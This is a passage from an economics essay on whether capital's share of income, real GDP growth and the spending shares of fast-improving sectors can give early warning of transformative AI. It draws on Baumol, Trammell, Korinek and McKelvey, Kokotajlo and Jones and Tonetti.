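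Workers can still become richer when labor's share of income falls. If output rises from 100 to 300 while labor's share falls from 60% to 30%, total pay rises from 60 to 90. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy wages are highest at a particular labor share, which depends on the amount of capital per worker. If labor's share is above that level, more automation lowers the share but raises wages. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages grow by 200% a year by year 80, even though nearly all income goes to capital.

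Market power is a more serious objection, because it can raise capital's share without any automation. Suppose a firm with $100 million of value added pays $65 million in wages. After its main rival closes, the firm raises prices enough to add $10 million to its value added, while its output, production methods and wage bill stay the same. Capital's share rises from 35% to 41%. *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (Jayakumar 2026) quotes a review in which the economist Loukas Karabarbounis reports that labor's share of US income in 2022 was the lowest since the Great Depression. He considers both technology and changes in product, labor and capital markets as explanations.

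Market power also complicates the cloud problem. If AI providers charge far more than their costs, the excess counts as capital income although it does not pay for any additional capital. Automation reduces the hours worked per unit of output, whereas a price increase does not, so a falling labor share is much better evidence of automation if hours per unit are also falling unusually fast.

People also argue that recessions disturb shares less than they disturb growth. If profits and wages both fall by 4%, growth turns negative but the shares do not change. In practice, profits tend to fall more than wages. If capital income starts at 40% of the total and falls by 10% while wages fall by 1%, capital's share drops from 40% to 37.7%. That is a small change compared with the swing in growth, but it would cancel about five years of the upward trend that Nordhaus measured. A year or two of data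 on shares is therefore not enough to show a trend.

Perhaps the most attractive feature of the capital share is its natural endpoint of 100%, but it would get there only with full automation. Almost full automation could have the opposite result. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which machines eventually do every task and another in which a few essential tasks always need people. Capital's share goes to 100% in the first, but labor's share goes to 100% in the second because the remaining human tasks become scarce. Output per person looks much the same in both for the next 75 years, so growth would not show which way the economy was going. The capital share would be more useful than growth only if it differed between the two futures sooner than output does.

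People might also choose to keep paying other people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes a world where all workers provide things that must come from a human, such as concerts or football matches, and people spend nearly all their income on them. Machines could then make everything else without driving labor's share to zero.

Looking at a single product can give an earlier sign of full automation. The Stanford lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital along the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot sells for $100, and its maker pays $10 in wages and $60 for parts. The parts supplier pays $30 in wages and buys nothing from other firms. The robot maker keeps $30 of its $40 of value added, so its own capital share is 75%. The supplier also keeps $30, so capital receives $60 of the $100, or 60%. If this figure reached 100% for robots and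 everything needed to make them, machines could reproduce without human work.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Hanson proposes a simpler milestone, the point at which computers and software receive as much income as human workers. He had earlier estimated that this would take several centuries if past trends continued, but he allows that a breakthrough could bring it sooner. Computers' share of income in US private business has recently fallen, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. Labor's share has averaged about 65% since 1950, more than 20 times computers' share.

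If σ is below 1, cheaper computers will widen that gap, and only automating more tasks can close it. In models like Jones and Tonetti's, both happen at once. Automating new tasks raises capital's share, while improving machines at tasks they already do lowers it. A flat share could therefore mean that little has changed or that two large changes have canceled each other.

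## The case that measured growth can miss the change

A flat growth rate can be as hard to interpret as a flat sector share. Several writers expect real GDP growth to look ordinary even during a technological upheaval, for different reasons. Statisticians may give too little weight to goods that have become cheap. New goods may draw spending away from the fastest-growing ones. Official price indexes may miss most of the improvement in AI. Or the figures may be accurate but come too late to serve as a warning.

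### Cheap goods and the choice of prices

US real GDP grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2021. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that figure is far too low, because a laptop with an internet connection would have cost many times an average income in 1960 if anyone could have built one. He says the figure is low because statisticians value every year's output at recent prices. Transistors cost almost nothing today, so they count for almost nothing in the GDP of 1960 or 1980, when they were expensive. If so, real GDP mostly tracks the goods that have improved least, such as housing, and would grow smoothly even after a huge jump in AI, because some goods would still be hard to make.

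Wentworth's example is an economy that produces 3 units of apples and 3 units of brass, at $1 per unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same.

| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $6.00 | $18.00 | 200% |
| New prices | $3.30 | $4.50 | 36% |
| Both (Fisher formula) | | | 102% |

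The Fisher formula, which BEA uses for chain weighting, multiplies the growth factors from the first two rows (3 and 1.36) and takes the square root.

In practice, measured growth used to depend heavily on the choice of base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the US economy grew in 1998 by 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. The gap between old and new prices had widened after BEA began adjusting computer prices for quality in the mid-1980s, which revealed enormous price declines. BEA regularly moved the base year forward, but this made the estimates for earlier years worse, which is Wentworth's complaint.

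Chain weighting, which BEA adopted in 1996, solves this problem because today's transistor prices no longer affect measured growth between 1974 and 1975. In Jones's example economy of computers and oranges, all the chain-weighted growth comes from computers. The claim that real GDP tracks the least improved goods is therefore not generally true of the official US figures. Wentworth knows that BEA uses chain weighting but thinks his conclusion still roughly holds over long periods.

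Wentworth's claim does hold if people spend a shrinking share of their money on the good that became cheap. In the example, brass fell from half of all spending to a third, so a further improvement in brass would add less to growth than the first one did. If people had bought 30 units instead of 15, brass would have kept its half. The claim therefore depends on a prediction about how buyers respond to lower prices, which could turn out differently for AI than for transistors.

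His warning about smooth curves also still holds. A small sector that grows very fast can add as much to the total as a large one that grows slowly. Steady total growth is therefore poor evidence that technology has advanced steadily or will continue to.

Wentworth suggests using 1960 prices to judge how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. The economist Philip Trammell disagrees in the comments on his own post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025). If someone invented a cheap way to make caviar and a car that ran on it, drivers would burn huge amounts of what is now a luxury. Output measured at today's prices would rise enormously, although the world would hardly have changed.

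### New goods that slow growth

Trammell's own argument does not depend on old or recent prices, and it works even if statisticians chain-weight perfectly. He describes an economy in which everyone has the same preferences and gets a satisfaction of

U = ln(x₁) + x₂

from x₁ units of good 1 and x₂ units of good 2. An extra unit of good 1 is worth 1/x₁, so it matters less the more people already have. An extra unit of good 2 is always worth 1.

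At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2% a year. In year 0, when each person has one unit, a breakthrough automates all production and makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same to make. For the next 14 years the economy's capacity grows by 30% a year, which multiplies it by 67 (all rates here compound continuously). People already have enough of good 1 that they value another unit of it less than a unit of good 2, so they put all the new capacity into good 2. Each person ends up with 1 unit of good 1 and 66 of good 2.

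After year 14, productivity in making good 1 grows by 100% a year, while productivity in making good 2 stops growing. Each time the price of good 1 halves, people buy twice as much, so they keep spending 1/67 of their money on it. Total growth is then 1/67 × 100% + 66/67 × 0%, or 1.5% a year.

| Period | Growth with good 2 | Growth if nobody had invented good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 2% | 2% |
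| Years 0 to 14 | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | 1.5% | 100% |

Yet people are much better off with good 2. In year 14 their satisfaction is ln(1) + 66, or 66. Without good 2 they would have 67 units of good 1, and their satisfaction would be ln(67), or about 4.2. From then on, satisfaction rises by 1 a year in both economies. The economy without good 2, which grows by 100% a year, therefore stays about 62 years behind the economy with it, which grows by 1.5%.

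Good 2 is introduced at a price so high that people at first buy none of it, so the usual complaint about new goods does not apply. That complaint is that statisticians miss what buyers gain when a product first appears at a price well below what they would have paid.

Measured growth can miss the change because people change what they buy as they get richer. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) explains that real GDP works as a measure of prosperity only when everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that someone whose budget doubles buys twice as much of everything. Under those conditions, growth in real consumption equals growth in a consistent measure of well-being. But real preferences are not homothetic, since a billionaire spends a much smaller share of his budget on basic food than a starving person does.

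Without such preferences, measured GDP depends on the route an economy took as well as where it ended up. Suppose food output grows by 5% a year, and people then invent string quartets, whose output grows by only 1%. As food becomes plentiful, spending moves to quartets and GDP growth falls from 5% toward 1%. If growth averages 3% over 50 years, GDP rises to 4.4 times its starting level, compared with 11.5 times in an economy that produced only food. If all the musicians then quit, GDP falls further. Both economies now have the same amount of food and nothing else, but their real GDP differs by a factor of more than two.

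Trammell acknowledges that in any given year, people in countries with higher GDP are nearly always better off, and that within a country, people are nearly always better off in booms than in recessions and in later centuries than in earlier ones. But all three patterns would hold even in a world where every new invention slowed growth, so they are weak evidence that the faster-growing of two possible futures would be better.

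Jess Riedel, commenting on the 2025 post, objected that this is "still basically Baumol". In the Baumol effect, sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending. Riedel changed the example so that good 2 is available from the start, but nobody wants it until they have enough of good 1. Growth still falls at that point, even though productivity growth in each sector is unchanged. The slowdown therefore comes from what people want, and AI won't necessarily make it more likely than past technology did. Riedel expects full automation to produce rapid growth as long as some people have ambitions without a natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

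Riedel is right that the arithmetic doesn't require new goods, but they make the argument harder to dismiss. If the Baumol effect came only from a few old services that are hard to automate, automating them would end it. However, new goods could keep replacing those services as the part of the economy where productivity grows slowly.

For that to happen, new goods must on average grow more slowly than old ones, and many do not. Trammell himself mentions semiconductors, whose output has grown much faster than that of musical performances. He still gives two reasons to expect new goods to grow slowly. First, when there are more kinds of goods, fewer researchers work on each. If a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity by 5% a year when they all work on one good, they might raise it by only 1% a year for each of five goods. Second, producers learn by making things, and they make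 few units of a good that is still new and expensive.

Growth can also hold steady without slow new goods. In another of Trammell's models, all goods eventually become free, one after another, and people can enjoy only so much of each. At any moment, they spend their money on the goods that will become free within the next year. A good half a year away from being free grows at about 290% a year, while one less than four days away grows 7.5 times as fast. But people spend 7.5 times as much on the slower-growing good, so both add equally to total growth, as does every other good people are buying. Total growth stays at 400% a year forever, even though the output of each good explodes in turn. The 400% figure only reflects how fast Trammell assumes goods become free. He suspects that growth in the richest countries has been so steady partly because of a similar process, in which people move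 on to new kinds of goods once they have plenty of the old ones.

How much weight does he give all this? In 2025 he called the effect real and underappreciated but not a very strong reason to expect slow growth. The 2026 essay puts numbers on his view. He thinks there is about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen tenfold. In the other two thirds of cases, he expects growth to depend on how fast machines can copy themselves. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so his central guess is that growth peaks at a million to ten million times today's rate. He is very unsure of this and gives a 1 in 4 chance that the peak is no more than ten times today's rate. The total probability of growth peaking at or below that level is

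1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

Cotra's definition of transformative AI sets the threshold at ten times today's growth. Trammell thinks growth is about equally likely to pass that threshold or fall short of it, even though he expects machines to do everything people can do now. New goods account for a fairly small part of the probability of slower growth. Most of it comes from things in fixed supply, and the remaining sixth covers slow adoption and regulation as well as new goods. His example proves that explosive technology can coincide with modest growth, but it gives little reason to expect this.

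### How fast AI itself is growing

Someone might accept all the official methods and still suspect that statisticians miss how quickly AI improves. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate what the figures would be if they counted that improvement. They imagine that all US data centers and AI laboratories are on an island, which imports electricity and labor and sells AI services to the mainland. The island's GDP, which they call "AI GDP", is the value of what it produces minus the value of what it imports.

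They start with estimates of how much electricity AI data centers use. From the power needs of each type of chip, they work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by the chip's rental price. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. They assume that half went to training and research and half to inference, which is answering users' requests. They set revenue from AI services at 1.5 times the cost of inference to allow for profit on the models and software. They count training as investment, as the national accounts already do with research.

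| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Minus labor | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

AI GDP grew by about 145% a year at current prices, and by 2025 it was similar in size to the revenue of US airlines. The equal split of computing between training and inference is a guess, because companies publish very little about it, but changing the split hardly affects the total. If inference had used 70% of the computing, AI GDP in 2025 would have been about $268 billion.

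The adjustment for quality matters far more. For inference, Korinek and McKelvey used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They sorted models into tiers by ability, found the cheapest model in each tier, and measured how its price per token changed from month to month. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so its arrival does not distort the result. Prices fell by about 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. Models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a complete answer fell by less, 94% a year, or a factor of 16.

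Spending on inference grew about 2.45-fold a year and each dollar bought 16 times as much, so inference output grew about 39-fold. Training grew almost 9-fold, because computing capacity tripled and better methods made each unit of capacity nearly three times as effective. Electricity and labor grew more slowly than either. Together, these figures imply that real AI GDP grew about 2,600% a year.

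At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about as much as the whole US economy. This does not mean AI had become half of the economy, because nobody would have bought that much AI at the old prices. The same was true of the computers in Whelan's calculation.

The growth rate also depends heavily on which prices one follows. Bontadini and colleagues found that the price of leading models, adjusted for ability, fell by only 38.5% a year. With that figure, inference output would have grown by about 300% a year instead of 3,800%. They compared the prices of successive leading models, whereas Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest way to get a fixed level of ability. A company that accepts last year's quality gets the large price cut, but one that always buys the best may pay almost as much as before.

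Even a perfect index of this kind would measure ability on benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI models, and a higher score may not be worth more to buyers. The blog Conversable Economist points out that users may value extra speed and power a lot up to some point and very little after that. Someone who wants a summary of a short email gains nothing from a model that can also prove theorems. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that many people use overpowered models for simple tasks, and describe their figures as showing AI's potential for rapid economic impact.

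Most AI services are inputs to other products, so better AI does not automatically raise GDP. Suppose a law firm switches to a model that is twice as good, at the same price, and writes the same contracts as before. Properly adjusted statistics would show more output from the AI company but also more input at the law firm, and the two would cancel out. GDP rises only if the firm produces more or better contracts, or needs fewer people and frees them for other work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most US firms still make little or no use of AI, which limits how much of its improvement can reach final products.

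Korinek and McKelvey give only an upper bound for AI's effect on the whole economy. If all the improvement in AI had passed into final goods and services, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

Even this bound depends on which year's prices are used. AI GDP was about 0.15% of US GDP in 2023 and grew 27-fold in real terms in 2024. At 2023 prices, that would add 3.9 points to GDP growth. At 2024 prices, it would add only about 0.3 points, because the original amount of AI had lost most of its value. The Fisher formula gives about 2 points, in line with the published bound. If statisticians could update the weights continuously, they would get about 0.8 points. Yearly updates are frequent enough for most goods, but not for one whose price falls by 90% in a year.

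The two economists do not claim that errors in measuring AI have distorted overall growth much so far, and they accept that similar errors were too small to explain earlier productivity slowdowns. They expect AI to be different later on because it might replace workers. Better computer chips made workers more productive, but production still required workers, which limited how much the chips could add to output.

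At present, AI companies mainly compete with each other, and last year's abilities soon sell for a fraction of their old price. Once a system can do an employee's job, buyers may compare its price with a salary rather than with the prices of other AI systems. If the price then stopped falling, growth in the quantity of AI would show up directly in revenue and GDP. Another 27-fold increase in quantity at constant prices would raise AI GDP from $251 billion to $6.8 trillion in one year. Demand could hardly grow that fast, but even a small part of such an increase would be visible in the national figures.

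But a worker's salary is only the most an employer would pay for AI to do the same work. If computing power is plentiful, competition could push the price of AI labor far below wages, toward the cost of running the chips. AI companies would then earn little while replacing many workers, and the gains would have to appear as higher output elsewhere in the economy. The direct effect that Korinek and McKelvey expect is therefore most likely while computing power is scarce. It may remain scarce for some time if demand for AI keeps rising faster than companies can build data centers.

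### Decisive events before growth accelerates

Daniel Kokotajlo's argument would hold even if real GDP measured everything perfectly. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come years before or after growth accelerates.

Better AI would cause both events, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. An AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Speeding up the whole economy might require designing new robots, testing them and building factories. Seizing power might be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments might also keep their best systems for themselves, and the technology would then hardly affect the market. AI-written propaganda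 could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safety measures.

Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. But growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850.

The precedent is weaker than it looks because world output doesn't show what was happening in the conquering countries. By rough estimates, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. An observer could have seen a change much earlier in the leading countries than in the world total. The same may be true of AI if it first speeds up growth in one or two countries.

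One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so growth should accelerate somewhat before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that raising growth noticeably might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that an AI industry capable of that would probably also have mastered the skills needed for at least one kind of disaster. This is plausible, but the 30% is only an illustration. GATE, the Epoch AI model, produces growth above 20% a year at that level of automation, and growth of 4% or 5% would presumably require much less automation.

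The Alignment Forum version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020), drew support and criticism. Matthew Barnett added that major technologies usually arrive well before the productivity growth they cause. He quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who note that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganization. Such a technology may even lower output at first.

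In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff the essay criticizes, still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano argued that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products. Companies could therefore put each generation to work, and the economy could speed up, in the months or years before a much better generation arrived. Kokotajlo found this argument helpful but still thinks that the point of no return will probably come first.

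Much of this disagreement is about how quickly companies can turn new abilities into output. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they expect it to affect growth with long and variable lags. For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth of 4% to 5% a year in advanced economies a much more reasonable baseline than 10% or more. If they are right, AI could be very capable for many years while growth stays moderate, as Kokotajlo's argument requires. The argument also requires some of those abilities to be dangerous, and a growth forecast is no evidence of that.

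The argument also depends on what counts as an acceleration. In reply to a commenter called Vaniver, Kokotajlo explained that he meant growth rising to a noticeably higher level, such as 9% a year or more. World growth could therefore double from today's rate before the point of no return without contradicting him, and that would have warned anyone following the statistics.

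## Whether a fast-improving sector's share rises or falls

A sector that improves faster than the rest of the economy sells more and charges less. Its share of spending rises if the extra sales outweigh the price cut and falls if they do not. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ).

### An economy with two sectors

Suppose one sector starts with 2% of all spending. Its output then changes by a factor of x, while the output of the other sector stays the same. Buyers will take x times as much of the first product only if its relative price changes by a factor of x^(−1/σ). Multiplying the price by the quantity gives the change in spending on it relative to the other product, x^((σ − 1)/σ). (This assumes homothetic preferences, so people do not change the mix of what they buy merely because they have become richer.)

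With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the small sector's share becomes

share = (0.02/x) / (0.02/x + 0.98)

With σ = 2, the exponent is one half and the share becomes

share = 0.02√x / (0.02√x + 0.98)

| σ | Output of the small sector | Its relative price | Its share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | falls by 99% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | a tenth as much | rises 100-fold | 17% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | falls by 90% | 17% |
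| 2 | 10,000 times as much | falls by 99% | 67% |

If σ is exactly 1, the share stays at 2% whatever happens to output.

The share reaches 17% both when the sector's output drops to a tenth and when it rises a hundredfold. The drop is like a failed harvest that makes bread scarce, and total output falls too. The hundredfold rise is a technological boom, and total output grows. A rise in AI's share from 2% to 17% would not by itself show whether AI had become plentiful or a chip shortage had made it expensive. The price would distinguish the two cases, since it rises in a shortage and falls in a boom.

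A shrinking share is just as ambiguous. The share drops to 0.2% if output rises tenfold and σ is 0.5, but also if output falls by 99% and σ is 2.

Even a sector with a high σ takes many years to become large. If its output grows by 40% a year and the rest of the economy doesn't grow, its share takes about 14 years to rise from 2% to 17%, and about another 14 to reach 67%.

### Baumol's argument

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, explained how progress in some sectors makes the products of others more expensive. He distinguished activities in which output per hour keeps rising from those in which it rises only occasionally. Air conditioner buyers do not care how many hours of work went into one, so the manufacturer can keep cutting them. In teaching and live music, the work is itself the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time,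 and the audience would object to reducing that time.

Wages connect the two kinds of activity. If factory productivity and wages both rise by 2% a year, the labor cost of an air conditioner stays the same. Musicians' wages have to keep up in the long run, or musicians would take other jobs. Since a concert still takes the same amount of labor, its cost rises by 2% a year relative to that of the air conditioner, without limit.

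The effect on shares depends on how buyers respond to the higher price. Baumol considered two possibilities. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, people keep dividing their spending in the same proportions and buy fewer and fewer concerts relative to air conditioners. He thought this had happened to handmade pottery and large country houses. But people might want both products in fixed proportions, which corresponds to a σ of zero. They might also want more of the stagnant product as they get richer, as Baumol thought they did with higher education.

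With fixed proportions, more and more workers have to move to the stagnant sector. If the number of workers is constant, total output grows at the rate

g = r / (1 + Ke^(rt))

where r is productivity growth in the progressive sector, t is the number of years that have passed, and K is the initial number of workers in the stagnant sector for each worker in the progressive one. The table takes r as 2% and starts with half of the workers in each sector.

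| Year | Progressive sector's share of workers and spending | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 27% | 0.54% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.24% |

Over the century, productivity in the progressive sector rises more than sevenfold, while the sector's share of spending falls by three quarters. Each sector's output still rises by about 76%. Growth slows only because fewer and fewer people work in the progressive sector, where productivity is rising.

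Baumol also made the stronger claim that technology fixes which group an activity belongs to, and this has held up less well. He counted retailing among the stagnant activities, but in the data that Jones and Tonetti use, total factor productivity in US retailing grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, as fast as in car manufacturing. The Baumol effect requires some sectors to lag, but which ones lag can change. AI could move teaching or medical diagnosis out of the stagnant group, and the effect would then come from the activities that remained in it.

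### Farming and computers

Farming is the usual example of a sector that improved enormously and shrank. Agriculture's share of US GDP fell from 17.4% in 1910 to 0.8% in 2018, according to Pardey and Alston (2021), in *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*. In the 18th century it had employed 80% to 90% of American workers, as the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) notes in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. Farms still employed close to half of them in the early 20th century, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*. Later figures from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) show both shares falling about elevenfold:

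| Year | Share of US workers | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 21.5% | 7.7% |
| 1945 | 16% | 6.8% |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 2000 (workers), 2002 (GDP) | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Meanwhile, the USDA Economic Research Service's *Productivity Growth in U.S. Agriculture* estimates that total farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2023. The agency also estimates, according to the farm news outlet AgNews 890, that hours worked on farms fell by more than 80% between 1948 and 2017 and that output per hour rose about 17-fold.

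Farming's falling share is weak evidence about σ for food. US real GDP rose roughly tenfold while farm output tripled, so farm output fell relative to the rest of the economy. If faster productivity growth made food relatively cheap, substitution alone should have had the opposite effect, at any σ above zero. A better explanation is that people do not eat much more as they get richer. Farming does show that a sector can lose nearly all of its share while producing far more, but someone who expects AI's share to shrink in the same way has to argue that people will at some point have enough AI, as they do with food.

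Costs added between the farm and the shop are another part of the explanation. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. If corn became free, the bag would still cost about $3.90, because transport, packaging and retailing would cost the same. Benjamin Jones calls such steps bottlenecks and concludes that "the economy is largely a story of what we do badly".

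Farm machinery took over most of the income within farming. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital, which has to include land here, received 65.5% of the income from US agriculture in 2021. But agriculture had shrunk to about 0.8% of GDP, so capital's income from it was only about half a percent of GDP.

Computers are a better test of σ because computing has grown far faster than the rest of the economy. The share of value added going to information technology (IT) rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, before the fall to 3.0% that Jones and Tonetti report. Charles Jones used the same series in his May 2026 slides. It measures the share of income earned by IT capital in US private business, whichever industry uses it, not the share of output produced by computer makers.

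An earlier version of the slides, from Charles Jones's October 2025 talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (also the title of his 2019 paper with Aghion and Benjamin Jones), plots IT's share of GDP on a scale from 2% to 3.2%. His February 2026 slides use the newer series instead. The gap between the two is probably due to their denominators, since private business produces roughly three quarters of GDP, and three quarters of 4.3% is 3.2%. Jones draws the same conclusion from both charts, but comparing the newer series' peak with the older series' latest value would exaggerate the decline.

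Computer prices and computers' share have both fallen since 2000, as a σ below 1 predicts, and Jones and Tonetti think this pattern may be very informative about AI. However, the data come from a 2024 BLS release, so they miss most of the boom in AI data centers. The share also started at zero, so it must have risen for decades before 2000, even as computers got cheaper. If the two-sector formula were the whole explanation, σ would have to have been above 1 before 2000 and below 1 afterwards. It seems more likely that in the early decades, firms kept finding new tasks for computers faster than the price of the old tasks fell.

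### More automation and better machines

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build this into a model by treating each task as a small sector of its own. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest. Production needs all of them, so σ is below 1. The automated tasks then play the part of Baumol's progressive sector, and their share of GDP equals capital's share of income. With a σ of one half, the formula is

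capital's share / labor's share = (β / (1 − β))² × (L / K)

where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. Suppose machines do half of the tasks and there are two machines for each worker. The ratio is then 1 × 1/2, so capital receives a third of income. If the number of machines doubles and they still do the same tasks, the ratio drops to 1/4 and capital receives only 20%. To bring capital back to a third, firms would have to raise the automated fraction from 50% to about 59%.

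The two forces are in a race, and the result depends on how fast firms automate. Suppose they automate a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, save 21% of output and lose 5% of their machines to wear, while the number of workers stays fixed and technology does not improve in any other way. In the long run, the model then gives these results:

| Remaining tasks that firms automate each year | Growth of output | Capital's share of income |
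|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 3% | 6% | 52% |
| 8% or more | 16% | 100% |

If 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, people eventually do almost none of the tasks but still receive two thirds of all income. The remaining tasks are essential, and each time their number halves, the same workers can spend twice as much time on each. For this reason, Aghion, Jones and Jones think nearly complete automation need not ruin workers. But the result depends on the pace of automation as much as on σ. At 8% a year, the tasks left to people shrink so fast that they stop holding production back, and the economy grows as if machines did everything.

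A steady share does not imply steady growth either. In another simulation, Aghion, Jones and Jones let technology improve by 2% a year and chose the pace of automation so that capital's share stayed constant for 150 years. GDP growth rose throughout, at an increasing rate. They also simulated an economy that alternates between 30 years with automation and 30 years without. This economy can combine a high capital share with slow growth, which they think at least superficially resembles the recent United States.

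The result in which labor keeps two thirds of income has a weakness that Charles Jones points out in the October 2025 slides: it holds exactly only as automation approaches 100%, so it may not describe any present economy. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) found a way around this by letting the machines themselves improve. In the form that Charles Jones's slides give,

capital's share = β / Z

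where Z is the productivity of machines at the tasks they do. Better machines lower capital's share because they make the automated tasks cheap.

In an economy where machines do 40% of tasks and Z is 1, capital receives 40% of income. If β and Z both grow by 2% a year, then after 35 years machines do 80% of tasks and are twice as good at them, but capital still receives 40%. People's share of tasks has fallen from 60% to 20%, so machines have taken over two thirds of the work people once did, which someone watching only the capital share would not have noticed.

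The balance cannot last, because β cannot pass 100%. If Z doubled again while β rose from 80% to 99%, capital's share would fall to about 25%. It would keep falling toward zero as long as machines kept improving and people still did some essential work. If machines took over that work too, the formula would no longer apply and capital's share would be 100%.

Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if US firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving as they did. Capital's share of private business income, which was 42% in 2023, would have fallen to practically zero. In farming, capital's share would have been at most 13% instead of 65.5%. By this estimate, capital's share of private business income moved rather little because a very large increase from automating new tasks roughly offset a very large decrease from improving machines.

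The estimate depends on how quickly firms automated, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. According to its answers, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, and firms automated around 2% of the remaining tasks each year. If the true pace was half that, the smallest gap between the improvement rates of machines and people that fits the data falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Benjamin Jones and Liu, using a different method, found little growth since 1960 in the productivity of machines at given manufacturing tasks. The logic of the offsetting forces is sound, though their historical size is uncertain.

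### Estimates of σ, and why AI could be different

Nearly all estimates of σ between capital and labor are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a mean of 0.3 from a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates for digital capital are also below 1, but Nordhaus found a σ above 1 for information capital.

Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be even lower than estimates of σ between capital and labor. When wages rise, a firm can use somewhat less of the tasks that people do, and it can also hand some of those tasks to machines. The estimates for capital and labor include both responses, while σ between tasks includes only the first. Jones and Tonetti set it to 0.3 and check their results with 0.1 and 0.5.

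Differences in σ greatly affect how far the share falls. In the two-sector economy, a tenfold rise in the small sector's output cuts its share from 2% to about 0.8% if σ is 0.7, but to about 0.01% if σ is 0.3. Economists can be fairly confident that a sector that only gets better at its old tasks will lose share, but they cannot predict how much.

The main reason to doubt that AI will follow this pattern is that it may replace labor itself. Charles Jones writes that automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors, and that machines might one day do every human task more cheaply. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes within any one task, even though the tasks are complements. AI can therefore take over one task after another while σ between tasks stays at 0.3. β rises instead, and once it reaches 100%, no human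 work is left for AI to complement.

Short of that point, AI's share depends on how much cheaper it is than the people it replaces. Suppose an economy spends $1,000 billion a year, including $100 billion paying people for tasks that AI then becomes able to do. If AI does the same amount of work for $90 billion, its share rises from zero to 9%. If competition later pushes the price down to $1 billion, its share falls to 0.1%, and buyers have $99 billion more to spend on other things than they did at the start. Benjamin Jones concludes that workers should hope for AI that is much better than they are at the tasks it takes over, since AI that is only slightly better would take their jobs without making anything much cheaper.

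He expects the gap to be large. A person can multiply two four-digit numbers in about a minute. His phone can do about 500 billion such multiplications in that time, using electricity that costs about 5,000 times less than the person's wage. For AI, this comparison understates the cost because it leaves out hardware. Electricity was only about 5% of the cost of AI computing in 2025, by Korinek and McKelvey's figures. While chips are scarce, AI that replaces workers could stay expensive enough to hold a large share for years.

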